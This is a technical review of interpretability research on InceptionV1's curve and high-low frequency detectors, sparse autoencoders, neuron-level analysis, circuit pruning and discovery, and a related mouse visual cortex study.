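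Two features belong to the same family if one matches the other after a rotation or reflection. Gorton measured this by rearranging one feature's blocks into each allowed order and keeping the highest similarity to the other feature. On a two-dimensional map of these similarities, the features formed clusters that largely matched the families the Circuits group had proposed by hand. An ordinary sparse autoencoder gave much blurrier boundaries between families. The blocks also show a feature's symmetry. A line feature looked the same after half a turn, while the curve features did so only after a full turn, which agrees with the 2020 finding that the curve neurons in mixed3b don't respond to curves turned by 180 degrees.

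This is a more objective way to define a family than sorting pictures. But Gorton trained the crosscoder to relate rotated copies, so it is to be expected that they end up together, and the evidence for the clusters is a visual map, not a numerical score. Gorton also mentions evidence that the curve features form a manifold, here a continuous curved shape in the space of activations. The natural shape for curves is a ring, because as a curve turns through 360 degrees, the layer's activations would travel around the ring and return to where they started.

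If there is a ring, there may be no definite number of curve detectors. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an autoencoder could represent such a shape. In capture, a small fixed group of features is active all the way around the ring and works as a coordinate system. A ring that lies flat in a plane needs only two coordinates, a sine and a cosine. In shattering, each feature is active only on a separate stretch of the ring. Dilution lies between these, with many overlapping, partly redundant features.

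Bhalla and colleagues first tested this on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. They mixed 48 shapes, including rings, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space and trained autoencoders that allowed a fixed number of active features at a time. Too few active features shattered the shapes, and too many diluted them. The autoencoders captured the shapes best with around four. Bhalla and colleagues also proved that capture must occur under certain conditions, including that no two learned directions are too similar. For a flat ring, the cosine of the angle between any two directions must stay below one third. If ten directions were spaced evenly around the ring, neighboring ones would be 36 degrees apart, with a cosine of about 0.8, so the proof doesn't cover a dictionary built like the family of curve neurons.

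Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of autoencoder on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, and looked at concepts such as years, temperatures and days of the week. The autoencoders needed far more features than the shapes have dimensions, which is called dilution. Individual features peaked at particular values and faded on either side, much like the tuning curves of the curve neurons. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary for general readers, gives the example of one feature that responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat, at opposite ends of a single temperature scale. Goodfire, where Bhalla and colleagues did much of this work, still considers sparse autoencoders useful as long as people interpret groups of features together.

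None of the experiments in the main paper used InceptionV1 or any other image model, so the result carries over to curves only by analogy. However, Fel, who shares first authorship, also co-wrote the study that found a single group of directions encoding curve orientation continuously. If the analogy holds, Gorton's new features cover more sections of a continuous ring of orientations that the ten neurons already partly covered. A larger autoencoder or a different penalty would then produce a different number of features at different orientations, and neither number would be wrong. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains why autoencoders trained on the same network often learn different features. Training autoencoders of several sizes on mixed3b would test whether the preferred orientations of the curve features stay the same.

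A ring would also weaken the link between the missing curve detectors and superposition. A curve halfway between two neurons' preferred orientations should excite both somewhat, so a direction between them detects the curve even if no unrelated features share neurons. The double-curve neurons are better evidence for superposition because their two orientations are far apart.

### Features from untrained networks

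A sparse autoencoder might find sensible features even in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, trained autoencoders on both versions and scored the features automatically. A large language model described each feature from passages that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages had activated the feature.

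In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. Both did much better than a control that gave every word a new random code each time it appeared, which left nothing consistent to find. In the smallest models, the trained network had a clearer advantage. Heap and colleagues suspect that random networks preserve much of the structure already in text, and that the autoencoder then recovers it.

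Features from random networks were simpler, though. At every depth, they tended to respond to one word or a few words, whereas features in deeper layers of trained networks depended less on particular words. So the experiment doesn't show that autoencoder features are worthless, but a high score for being easy to describe doesn't prove that the network learned the feature. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, list sparse autoencoders among several methods with this problem. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions in a dead salmon that seemed to respond to human emotions. They want researchers to test every explanation against explicit alternatives.

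Heap and colleagues studied only language models, but the concern applies to Gorton's paper, which has no comparison with an untrained InceptionV1. Photographs contain edges, gradients and curves whether or not a network has learned to detect them. The brightness-gradient feature in conv2d1 might also appear in a random network. The evidence for the curve features is stronger because Gorton measured their response to drawn curves across many orientations and radii, and because some of them match neurons the Circuits group studied in other ways. Still, nobody can say how much of the gap-filling depends on training until someone runs the same autoencoder on random weights.

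### The return to neurons

In autumn 2026, some researchers argued that the field should go back to studying neurons. Cammarata distinguishes studying a network's own neurons and circuits from training a second model to extract a list of features. Sparse autoencoders are the main example of the second approach. Cammarata thinks the field adopted it because early examples of superposition had convinced people, including Cammarata, that networks were hopelessly tangled.

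Part of the new evidence comes from image models. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 that differ in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, which the larger versions divided among several neurons. This counts against the idea that networks pack unrelated things together when they run short of neurons, since the small versions should then have the most confusing neurons. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining neurons with several meanings to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one thing and then comes to detect related things. In the essay's example, a language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

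The other evidence comes from language models only. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they tested raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of neurons were enough to tell text that makes a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic. Kowal, Lewis and McGrath of Goodfire are on both this paper and the one about manifolds, so the company's researchers are pursuing both approaches.

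The 2.9% figure comes from a single model, and a pseudonymous critic soon tested how far it generalises. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open language models must keep active to stay within the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed for each word or piece of a word grew about twentyfold, so a person would have far more neurons to interpret in the largest model.

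Shone and Dunlap, in work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, defend neurons as meaningful units based on what they add to the output. They too studied only language models. They found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it, but changing a fact usually required changing many neurons. In one of their examples, a neuron's inputs seem unrelated, but it adds the name John both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper.

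Checking how later neurons use mixed3b's outputs, as Cammarata did for the old car example, could settle what the double-curve neurons and the gap-filling features are. If a neuron in mixed4a responds the same way to neuron 359's two curves, the double curve is a real feature of the network, regardless of what an autoencoder does with it. If neurons in mixed4a respond to a curve in a gap by adding up the mixed3b neurons that Gorton's feature combines, that feature is part of how InceptionV1 works. Gorton's paper stops at mixed3b and doesn't trace the weights needed to answer either question.

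## How the weights build a curve detector

The Circuits group claimed to know how InceptionV1 detects curves, as well as which curves it responds to. By its account, each curve neuron in mixed3b adds up detections of lines and smaller curves from mixed3a, and the weights on those detections form a rough picture of the curve.

### From edges to curves

The first layer, conv2d0, contains Gabor filters, small striped patches of weights that respond to an edge at one angle and one exact position. Neurons in conv2d1 combine several of these filters, including pairs that are negatives of each other, so they respond to an edge whichever side is lighter. The next layer, conv2d2, combines edges into short lines and tiny curves, mixed3a combines those into longer lines and larger curves, and mixed3b contains the ten curve detectors. In all the later steps, a neuron has positive weights from earlier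 detectors whose orientation is tangent to its own shape, at positions along that shape.

*Curve Detectors* describes two less obvious kinds of neuron in conv2d2 that feed into later curve detectors. Some respond most strongly to several nested curves in the same orientation, and the researchers believe they help later neurons tolerate a wide range of radii. Others respond to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it, and their input partly explains why later curve detectors respond more strongly to curves with bristles.

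For the last step, from mixed3a to mixed3b, Olah and colleagues looked at the 5×5 grid of weights that connects one early curve detector to one full curve detector. When the two are tuned to the same orientation, the grid contains an arc of strong positive weights surrounded by zero or slightly negative weights. When they are tuned to opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative. If their orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the early detector fits better.

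In this example with invented numbers, a curve neuron takes input from three positions along its arc. At each position, its weights are +2 for the early detector for the neuron's own orientation, −2 for the detector for the opposite orientation and +1 for a line detector. Its constant $b$ is −10. The middle columns show each detector's activation summed over the three positions.

| Image | Same curve (+2) | Opposite curve (−2) | Line (+1) | Weighted sum, including −10 | Activation |
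|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching curve | 16 | 3 | 9 | 32 − 6 + 9 − 10 = 25 | 25 |
| Opposing curve | 3 | 16 | 9 | 6 − 32 + 9 − 10 = −27 | 0 |
| Straight line | 6 | 6 | 18 | 12 − 12 + 18 − 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

The example reproduces the main pattern in the real measurements. The neuron fires strongly for its own curve and weakly for a straight line, and an opposing curve pushes it further below zero than a blank image does. The table gives the early detectors a small response to the wrong curve (the 3s) because real mixed3a detectors have such echoes. Without the negative weights, the opposing curve would score 6 + 9 − 10 = 5, and the neuron would also have an echo. Inhibition from opposing curves is therefore a plausible reason why the echoes disappear in mixed3b, though the example shows only that it could work.

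Parallel lines suggest a repeating texture, so they should count against a curve. *Curve Detectors* proposes that the network penalises them partly by giving positive weight to detectors of perpendicular lines, which parallel lines switch off. A detector's activation can't fall below zero, so this limits how much parallel lines can subtract. As a side effect, actual perpendicular lines excite the curve neuron, which may explain combing.

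### One circuit, rotated

The weights of one curve neuron look like a rotated copy of another's. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, called this equivariance, borrowing a term from mathematics. A function $f$ is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output:

$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

Here $x$ is the image around some point, $f(x)$ is the list of the ten neurons' activations there, and $g$ is a rotation. If the ten neurons were evenly spaced, turning the image by 36 degrees would shift each activation to the next neuron in the list. Correspondingly, the connection between two neurons depends on the angle between their orientations, not on the orientations themselves. An early detector excites the full detector that shares its orientation and inhibits the one facing the opposite way, and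 the arc in the weights turns with the pair.

The property is only approximate, as the gaps in the family's coverage show. Olah and colleagues illustrated the circuit with four curve detectors 90 degrees apart, and acknowledged choosing them for their clean weights and even spacing. A 90-degree rotation is also the easiest case, because it maps a square grid of weights exactly onto itself, while a 36-degree rotation does not. Olah and colleagues warned that one neuron in a family may be wired slightly differently or have a small exception, which someone who studied a single member and assumed the others matched would miss.

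Equivariance nevertheless saves a lot of work, since one template describes the whole family. It also extends to the next layer, where a circle detector in mixed4a gives positive weight to curve detectors arranged in a ring. The small circle detectors in mixed3a combine small curves from conv2d2 in the same way.

To test their understanding, Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1, with half its neurons constrained to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. They did no tuning and the network's accuracy was "abysmal", but its mixed3b layer contained recognisable curve detectors, which they counted as a successful prediction. Because the architecture guarantees the rotated copies, the informative part is that a curve detector formed at all.

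### What the pictures of weights leave out

Because of the bottleneck in the 5×5 branch, each 5×5 grid is the product of two sets of stored weights. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, called such products "expanded weights":

$$W_{ij}(u,v)=\sum_{k=1}^{32} p_{ik}\,q_{kj}(u,v)$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the weight from mixed3a neuron $i$ to bottleneck channel $k$, and $q_{kj}(u,v)$ is the weight from that channel to curve neuron $j$ at offset $(u,v)$. In practice they compute expanded weights by taking gradients through the network after replacing each non-linear step with its closest linear equivalent. They prefer to skip the bottleneck because its channels carry so much compressed information that they often have several meanings.

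The formula omits the ReLU that follows the compression. Suppose that a bottleneck channel has a weight of +1 from early detector A and −1 from early detector B, and passes its value to a curve neuron with weight +1. The expanded weights are then +1 for A and −1 for B. If A fires at 5 and B at 3, both the formula and the network give 2. But if B alone fires at 5, the formula gives −5, whereas the network gives 0 because the ReLU sets the channel's negative value to 0. For B to inhibit the curve neuron by itself, some other channel must respond positively to B and have a negative weight to the curve neuron. The expanded weight for B would be negative with or without such a channel, so it doesn't show whether B can inhibit the curve neuron by itself.

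So a negative expanded weight from an opposing curve detector doesn't establish that opposing curves inhibit the neuron. The photographs provide some evidence that they do, since neuron 379's lowest values came from curves more than 45 degrees off its orientation. The two kinds of evidence support each other, and the omission probably doesn't change the overall account.

It can matter a lot elsewhere. Some neurons in mixed3b detect boundaries by responding to a change between fine and coarse texture in either direction. Neurons two layers back that respond to fine texture excite the boundary neuron in one context and inhibit it in another. Voss and colleagues found that the two effects cancel in the expanded weights, so the texture neurons appear to have no influence.

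The small weights are a bigger gap in the explanation. Each curve neuron has 256 × 25 = 6,400 expanded weights, and the group's explanation covers the large ones from lines and early curves. Olah and colleagues saw nothing in the rest that suggested a second cause of firing. Voss and colleagues wrote that they "don't know" how much those weights hide.

Many small weights can have a large total effect if their contributions have the same sign. If 6,000 weights each contributed 0.01 with a random sign, their total would typically be under 1, but it would be 60 if all the signs agreed. The bottleneck also makes the weights depend on one another. The branch's 96 neurons have 614,400 expanded weights, but the network stores only about 85,000 numbers to produce them. Some of the small weights may therefore be by-products of sharing 32 channels and have no separate function.

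### A curve detector written by hand

In the group's most unusual test, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built the circuit themselves. They set the weights of an artificial network by hand and compared its curve neurons with InceptionV1's, as reported in *Curve Circuits*. Olah and colleagues had called this a cleanroom reimplementation, a software term for rewriting a program from a description of what it does, without copying the original code. In his talk slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described the result as hundreds of neurons over five layers, with a small Python program filling in the weights.

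The curve detector circuit has about 50,000 parameters. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah gave that figure for the largest circuit the researchers had carefully understood, and called writing weights by hand "a very high standard for understanding systems". The largest language models at the time had hundreds of billions of parameters.

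Cammarata and colleagues tested both sets of neurons on drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, and the artificial neurons responded approximately as the natural ones did. The described algorithm is therefore enough on its own to make a network respond to drawn curves much as InceptionV1 does. The test is demanding because a vague or mistaken description would not have produced a working detector, and it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of what a picture of weights looks like.

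The copy doesn't show that InceptionV1 works the same way, since networks with different weights can respond alike to a limited set of stimuli. The designers also knew InceptionV1's circuit well, so the copy depends on their interpretation of it, though not on its exact weights.

Unlike the real neurons, the handwritten network was not robust to changes in colour and texture. Some of the unexplained weights in the real circuit may account for this difference. One candidate is a circuit in which colour-contrast detectors make line detectors fire more strongly when the colours on either side of the line differ. Comparing the two networks on random photographs would show how much of neuron 379's behaviour on natural images the simple algorithm reproduces. One could also replace the real neurons in InceptionV1 with the artificial ones and measure how far accuracy falls.

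Editing weights tests whether the network relies on the circuit as described. Olah's slides report such an edit for dog heads, where removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify right-facing animals. *Curve Detectors* suggested that editing the curve circuit could remove the unwanted perpendicular lines from the group's curve tracer. This would be a good test of the account of combing, but the article only proposed it.

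### Pruning a network down to one feature

Hamblin, a researcher at Harvard, and two colleagues asked what justifies choosing some connections and ignoring the rest, and how much of a neuron's behaviour survives the choice. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, answered with an automatic method. It scores every kernel (the grid of weights joining one neuron to another, like the 5×5 grids above) by how much it matters to a chosen neuron, and deletes the kernels with the lowest scores. The score they settled on was

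$$S=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left|a_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}}\right|$$

where $a_{h,w}$ is the kernel's own output at one position in an $H\times W$ grid and $f$ is the response of the chosen neuron. A kernel scores highly if its output is large and the neuron is sensitive to it. They did not retrain the network after pruning, so whatever remained was already there.

Hamblin and colleagues tested several ways of scoring which kernels to keep, using 60 randomly chosen neurons in each of several networks, including AlexNet, Inception and ResNet18. For each neuron they kept between 99% and 0.1% of the relevant kernels and measured how well the pruned circuit's responses to 2,000 random ImageNet photographs correlated with the original responses. Scores based on gradients preserved the responses better than keeping the kernels with the largest weights. The Circuits group generally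 chose connections by size, but the comparison doesn't directly test its practice, because Hamblin and colleagues ranked kernels by size across the whole path from the pixels, whereas the Circuits group followed the strongest connections back from one neuron at a time.

How far a neuron could be pruned varied widely. In a version of AlexNet trained to have few large weights, all 896 neurons in the last three convolutional layers still correlated above 0.99 with their original responses when half their kernels were removed. A few neurons still worked with 0.1% of their kernels, but pruning to that level cut about 81% of the circuits off from the image. In the most extreme case, the circuit for a neuron in AlexNet's third layer shrank from 12,864 kernels to 13 and still closely tracked the original. Its most important computation appeared to be detecting a magenta dot in one part of its receptive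 field, though its feature visualization suggested something far more complicated.

Hamblin and colleagues studied a neuron in AlexNet that detects concentric circles. They drew 90-degree arcs of many sizes and angles, then pruned the network to preserve the neuron's response to a single arc. The remaining circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at that angle, but no longer to arcs at other angles. Circuits for two different angles shared less than 10% of their kernels. Right-angled corners inhibited the neuron, and this inhibition also separated by angle. These results agree with the Circuits group's idea that networks assemble circles from separate curve detectors in different orientations, but they come from a different network and concern a circle detector, one stage after the curve detectors themselves.

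The method could also help with the dispute over the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1. If that neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars, the same kernels should account for its response to each. In AlexNet, Hamblin and colleagues tested a neuron that responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders, and found largely separate circuits that shared mainly the first layer. When they split the images at random instead, the two circuits were nearly the same. At least one neuron therefore combines two distinct computations, although this isn't direct evidence about the neuron in InceptionV1.

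Hamblin and colleagues included Inception in their comparison of methods but did not re-derive its curve circuit. Applying the method to the ten neurons of mixed3b would be straightforward and would show whether the surviving kernels come from lines and early curves. The correlation would measure how much the many small weights contribute.

### Finding circuits automatically

*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) starts from a concept instead of a neuron. Given a few example images, its method scores each pair of neurons in successive layers by the first neuron's activation and its influence on the next layer. It then picks a fixed number of neurons per layer and revises the choice until it stops changing. With 100 photographs of cars and five neurons per layer, the method recovered all four neurons of the car circuit that the Circuits group had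 found by hand in InceptionV1. These were the car detector in mixed4c and its three inputs in mixed4b.

It also found more neurons selective for cars in every layer studied, including mixed4d. This finding fits poorly with the 2020 claim that the car feature has no neuron of its own after mixed4c and is spread over dog detectors. It gives some support to Cammarata's later retraction, though Rajaram and colleagues didn't examine the question.

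They also tested whether circuits affect the network's output by fine-tuning InceptionV1 on composite images of two objects, such as a tabby cat and a pair of pyjamas, and disabling the circuit for one object. Disabling circuits found by the new method had a large effect on accuracy, while disabling neurons chosen by weight size had a negligible effect, about the same as disabling random ones. When they disabled the sports car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it was about equally likely to choose any class that included a loafer. This is the kind of causal test Leavitt and Morcos asked for, and it counts against using weight size to find important neurons in late layers. It doesn't show whether weight size is also a poor guide in early layers, where much of the evidence comes from the spatial pattern of the weights.

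The method also had a practical use. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, is easily misled by writing in a picture. Removing a circuit for text, which took out 6% of the connections in one layer, raised CLIP's accuracy on traffic lights with misleading labels from 3% to 87%.

Rajaram and colleagues did not re-derive the curve circuit either, because their InceptionV1 experiments began at mixed4b. More recent work has mostly moved towards whole concepts and object categories. Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025), in *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, extended Hamblin's approach to the connections behind each output category, using AlexNet as the case study. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) aims to find finer-grained circuits for concepts, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a discovered circuit is stable.

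*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of cross-layer superposition, in which a feature is spread over more than one layer, and concludes that understanding InceptionV1 as a whole needs more work. If any curve features are spread this way, a circuit drawn only from mixed3a to mixed3b would miss part of how the network represents them.

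## High-low frequency detectors in networks and in mouse visual cortex

High-low frequency detectors respond when one side of their field contains fine texture and the other side is coarse or smooth. They are named for spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles in a given distance, which is high for fine patterns and low for coarse ones. Fifteen of them are in mixed3a, the layer just before InceptionV1's main curve detectors. Neuroscientists had already found curve detectors in animals, and it was easy to guess that a network might build them from edges. High-low frequency detectors were a surprise. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) wanted to show that the Circuits group's methods also work on features that people wouldn't think of in advance. Because the group found these detectors in networks first, looking for them in an animal is a harder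 test of universality.

### What makes them fire

The feature visualizations all have a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. For neuron 136, the researchers also optimised a batch of images that had to differ from one another. The details varied, but every image kept the contrast in frequency. The fine side contained only greens and magentas, which may reflect colour responses in some of the input neurons.

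The photographs that activated neuron 136 usually showed a textured object in focus against a blurred background, such as the mesh of a microphone or the feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the neuron also fired for an MP3 player's brushed metal beside its shiny screen, and for the text of a watermark, so it responds to the change in texture whether or not an object ends there.

Schubert and colleagues then drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They rotated the images through the full circle and varied the ratio between the two frequencies, partly to check that the results didn't depend on one pair of patterns. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen neurons covered all 360 degrees.

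There is less evidence for these detectors than for curve detectors. The photographs come only from the top of neuron 136's activation range, and the article has no hand-labelled set like the 800 images for neuron 379, so nobody knows what share of these neurons' activation comes from changes in frequency. The article includes five of the seven kinds of argument in "Zoom In", leaving out rotated photographs and a handwritten copy of the circuit.

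### Two ingredients, arranged in space

A network could build a high-low frequency detector in at least two ways. It could detect small changes in texture at a given angle and then line these detections up, much as it lines up small curves to make a larger one. Or it could use inputs that respond to fine or coarse texture at any angle, and the detector's orientation would then come entirely from where it looks for each kind.

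The weights support the latter. Most of the strong connections from conv2d2 to neuron 110 of mixed3a are positive on the left and negative on the right, or the reverse. The other high-low frequency detectors have the same structure at other angles and receive input from the same two groups of conv2d2 neurons. One group appears to respond to fine textures and the other to coarse ones.

To check that the groups were real, Schubert and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). This method approximates a large table of numbers with a few shared patterns, and describes each row by how much of each pattern it contains. With two patterns, the weight from conv2d2 neuron $i$ to detector $j$ at offset $(u,v)$ becomes

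$$W_{ij}(u,v)\approx h_i\,H_j(u,v)+l_i\,L_j(u,v),\qquad h_i,\,l_i\ge 0$$

Here $h_i$ and $l_i$ measure how strongly neuron $i$ belongs to each of two components, which Schubert and colleagues call the HF-factor and the LF-factor, for high and low frequency. The small maps $H_j$ and $L_j$ show where detector $j$ uses each factor. Only the maps can have negative values.

Here is an example with invented weights for one detector and just two positions.

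| Input neuron | Weight on the left | Weight on the right | Membership in HF | Membership in LF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine texture A | +4 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Fine texture B | +2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Coarse texture C | −3 | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Coarse texture D | −6 | +6 | 0 | 6 |

The HF map is +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and the LF map is the opposite. Multiplying each membership by its map gives back the weights. If memberships could be negative, one component would be enough, with memberships of 4, 2, −3 and −6. Requiring non-negative memberships forces inputs with opposite effects into separate components, so getting two opposed components proves little. The finding is that one component contains fine-texture neurons and the other coarse-texture neurons, and that the same two components serve every detector.

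The six detectors have 6 × 9 × 192 = 10,368 weights from conv2d2, since each looks at a 3×3 grid of positions. The factored version needs only 492 numbers, but Schubert and colleagues don't report how much of the original weights it reproduces.

They also traced the detectors back to conv2d1, two layers earlier, and found the same two components. For this they used expanded weights, which leave out the ReLUs, and acknowledged that the result is "not a great approximation" of the network's behaviour. They thought it still gave a reasonable idea of how an early neuron would influence a detector if the neurons between them were firing. The connection from conv2d2 also has a bottleneck, which may make the components look cleaner than they are, because it already forces the weights through a small number of channels, much as the factorisation does.

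To test what the components detect, the researchers used synthetic images, each with a single frequency, at wavelengths from the full width of the image down to a tenth of it. The HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones, and orientation made little difference. This supports the idea that the detectors combine general measures of fineness rather than a few specific textures.

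Neuron 181 of conv2d2 looked like an exception among the inputs because it already detects a contrast in texture. Its weights to neuron 70 of mixed3a still follow the pattern of the fine-texture inputs, perhaps because it responds more strongly to high frequencies. The network could instead have lined up neuron 181's detections along the boundary, and the weights would then have formed a positive stripe down the middle.

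### How later neurons use them

High-low frequency detectors feed many kinds of neuron in mixed3b, including ones for bumps, curve-like shapes and textures, but their main use is in boundary detection. The researchers ranked mixed3b neurons by the overall size of their weights from these detectors (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Eight of the top twenty take part in some form of boundary detection.

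Neuron 345 of mixed3b, for example, detects vertical boundaries. High-low frequency detectors excite it if the texture changes across a vertical line, whichever side is finer. This makes sense for finding objects, because an object can have finer texture than its background, like a feathered bird against the sky, or coarser texture, like a smooth cup on a woven cloth. It also accounts for the cancelling effects that Voss and colleagues found in the expanded weights of boundary detectors. Neuron 345 also takes input from edges, colour contrasts and line endings.

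A boundary detector can also have negative weights from the high-low frequency detectors at some angle. A change in texture at that angle then lowers its activation, so in effect the detector requires the surface to continue in that direction.

These findings come from reading the weights. Schubert and colleagues didn't switch off the fifteen neurons to measure how much boundary detection suffers. Weight size can be a poor guide to importance, so the ranking shows where the detectors' output goes but not how much the network depends on it.

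### The same circuit in other networks

Olah and colleagues had already listed high-low frequency detectors among the features they had seen in several networks. Schubert and colleagues also looked for the underlying circuit.

| Network | Layer | Depth in network | Similar neurons shown | Fine and coarse components found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% | Yes, fifteen | Yes |
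| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% | Yes | Yes |
| InceptionV3 | Conv2d_4a | Not given | No | Yes |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% | Yes | Not reported |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% | Yes | Yes |
| AlexNet trained on Places | Not given | Not given | Candidates in three orientations | Not reported |

The matches are single neurons, not combinations chosen to imitate InceptionV1's detectors. The detectors' exact orientations differ slightly between networks, but each network's family covers the full circle. The researchers also factored the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and again found one fine-texture and one coarse-texture component, with nearly opposite maps. Some of these networks have no bottleneck at this point, so the bottleneck can't fully explain the two components in InceptionV1.

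The factored weights show that these neurons also have similar inputs in a similar arrangement. This is better evidence for universality than similar visualizations alone, since neurons with similar visualizations may still be different features. High-low frequency detectors are one of the few cases in the thread where researchers checked both the feature and the circuit.

The comparison has several weaknesses:

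- Schubert and colleagues don't say how many high-low frequency detectors each network has, how they searched for them, or whether they looked in any network and found none.
- There is no baseline. Running the same factorisation on randomly chosen neurons would show how often a fine and a coarse component turn up by chance.
- The tuning curves are for InceptionV1 only, so the other networks' detectors rest on visualizations and weights.
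- AlexNet is a weak test of the circuit. Its detectors are in the second layer, and the first can do little more than pick out edges, stripes and patches of colour. A second-layer detector has few other ways to tell one texture from another.

The similar depths are also weaker evidence than they seem, because AlexNet has only eight layers with weights, and moving one layer up or down would change the relative depth by more than ten percentage points. All of these networks are convolutional and learned from photographs, many of which have a sharp subject in front of a blurred background. Schubert and colleagues accept that one could design a synthetic dataset that wouldn't produce the detectors. The evidence for the detectors is weakest in the Places network, the only one in the comparison trained on something other than ImageNet.

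Later statements by the original group don't fill these gaps. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that early vision in the image-and-caption model CLIP has many of the same features as other vision models. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, wrote that many vision features "appear to be universal", but this informal essay gives no new counts. A search of a few dozen networks by an outside group, using one fixed procedure, would add much more evidence.

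### Two-part neurons in the mouse

Olah and colleagues had said that finding a predicted feature in a brain would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality, and some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors were a candidate. Cells tuned to curves couldn't provide that evidence because neuroscientists already knew about them.

The closest result so far comes from Andreas Tolias's group. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) studied V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. They were investigating invariance, or how far an image can change without reducing a neuron's response, and weren't looking for high-low frequency detectors. Simple cells, for example, respond to an edge or stripe at one angle and one position, while complex cells respond to the same angle but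 tolerate shifts in position.

The researchers used a method called an inception loop, which is unrelated to InceptionV1. On the first day, they showed an awake mouse 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet while a microscope recorded the activity of thousands of V1 neurons through a fluorescent signal. Overnight, they trained a small convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any image. They used this model to design images for particular neurons, then showed these images to the same mouse on the second day and recorded the same neurons. Across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, the model's predictions had a median correlation of 0.71 with the real responses, after adjusting for noise in the recordings.

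The image design is feature visualization applied to a model of a brain. For each neuron, the researchers first synthesised a single best image, then a set of 20 images that should excite the neuron strongly and differ as much as possible. They minimised

$$L=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\max\Big(0.85-\frac{r_i}{r_{\text{best}}},\,0\Big)-\lambda\,\min_{i,j}\,d(I_i,I_j)$$

where $r_i$ is the predicted response to image $I_i$, $r_{\text{best}}$ is the response to the best image, and $d$ is the distance between two images in pixels. The first term penalises any image that falls below 85% of the best response. The second rewards the set for keeping its two most similar images far apart, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters.

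For many neurons, the images had two parts. One part of the neuron's receptive field always contained the same pattern, and the other contained different crops of a single texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. Bernstein Network, a research network in computational neuroscience, compares the texture part to a bird's plumage and the fixed part to the arrangement of a mouth and nose on a face. To test for bipartite invariance, Ding and colleagues combined the fixed part of the best image with random crops of an optimised texture and showed the new images to the mice.

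| Images shown to the mice | Average response |
|---|---|
| The 20 varied images | 75% of the response to the best image |
| Fixed part plus crops of texture | 86% of the response to the varied images |
| Crops of texture across the whole field | 31% of the response to the varied images |
| Photographs as close to the best image as the varied ones | 63% of the response to the varied images |
| Random changes to the best image, equally close | 55% of the response to the varied images |

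The two-part description therefore captures most of what excites these neurons, unlike a description of texture alone. The last two rows show that images near the best one do not all excite the neurons equally well. Ding and colleagues got similar results with electrodes in place of the fluorescent signal and with a different model architecture.

### The evidence on spatial frequency

The link to high-low frequency detectors depends on how fine the patterns are in each part. Ding and colleagues compared the two parts in 1,200 randomly chosen neurons from six mice. The texture part contained higher frequencies than the fixed part in 77% of the neurons and lower frequencies in 4.8%.

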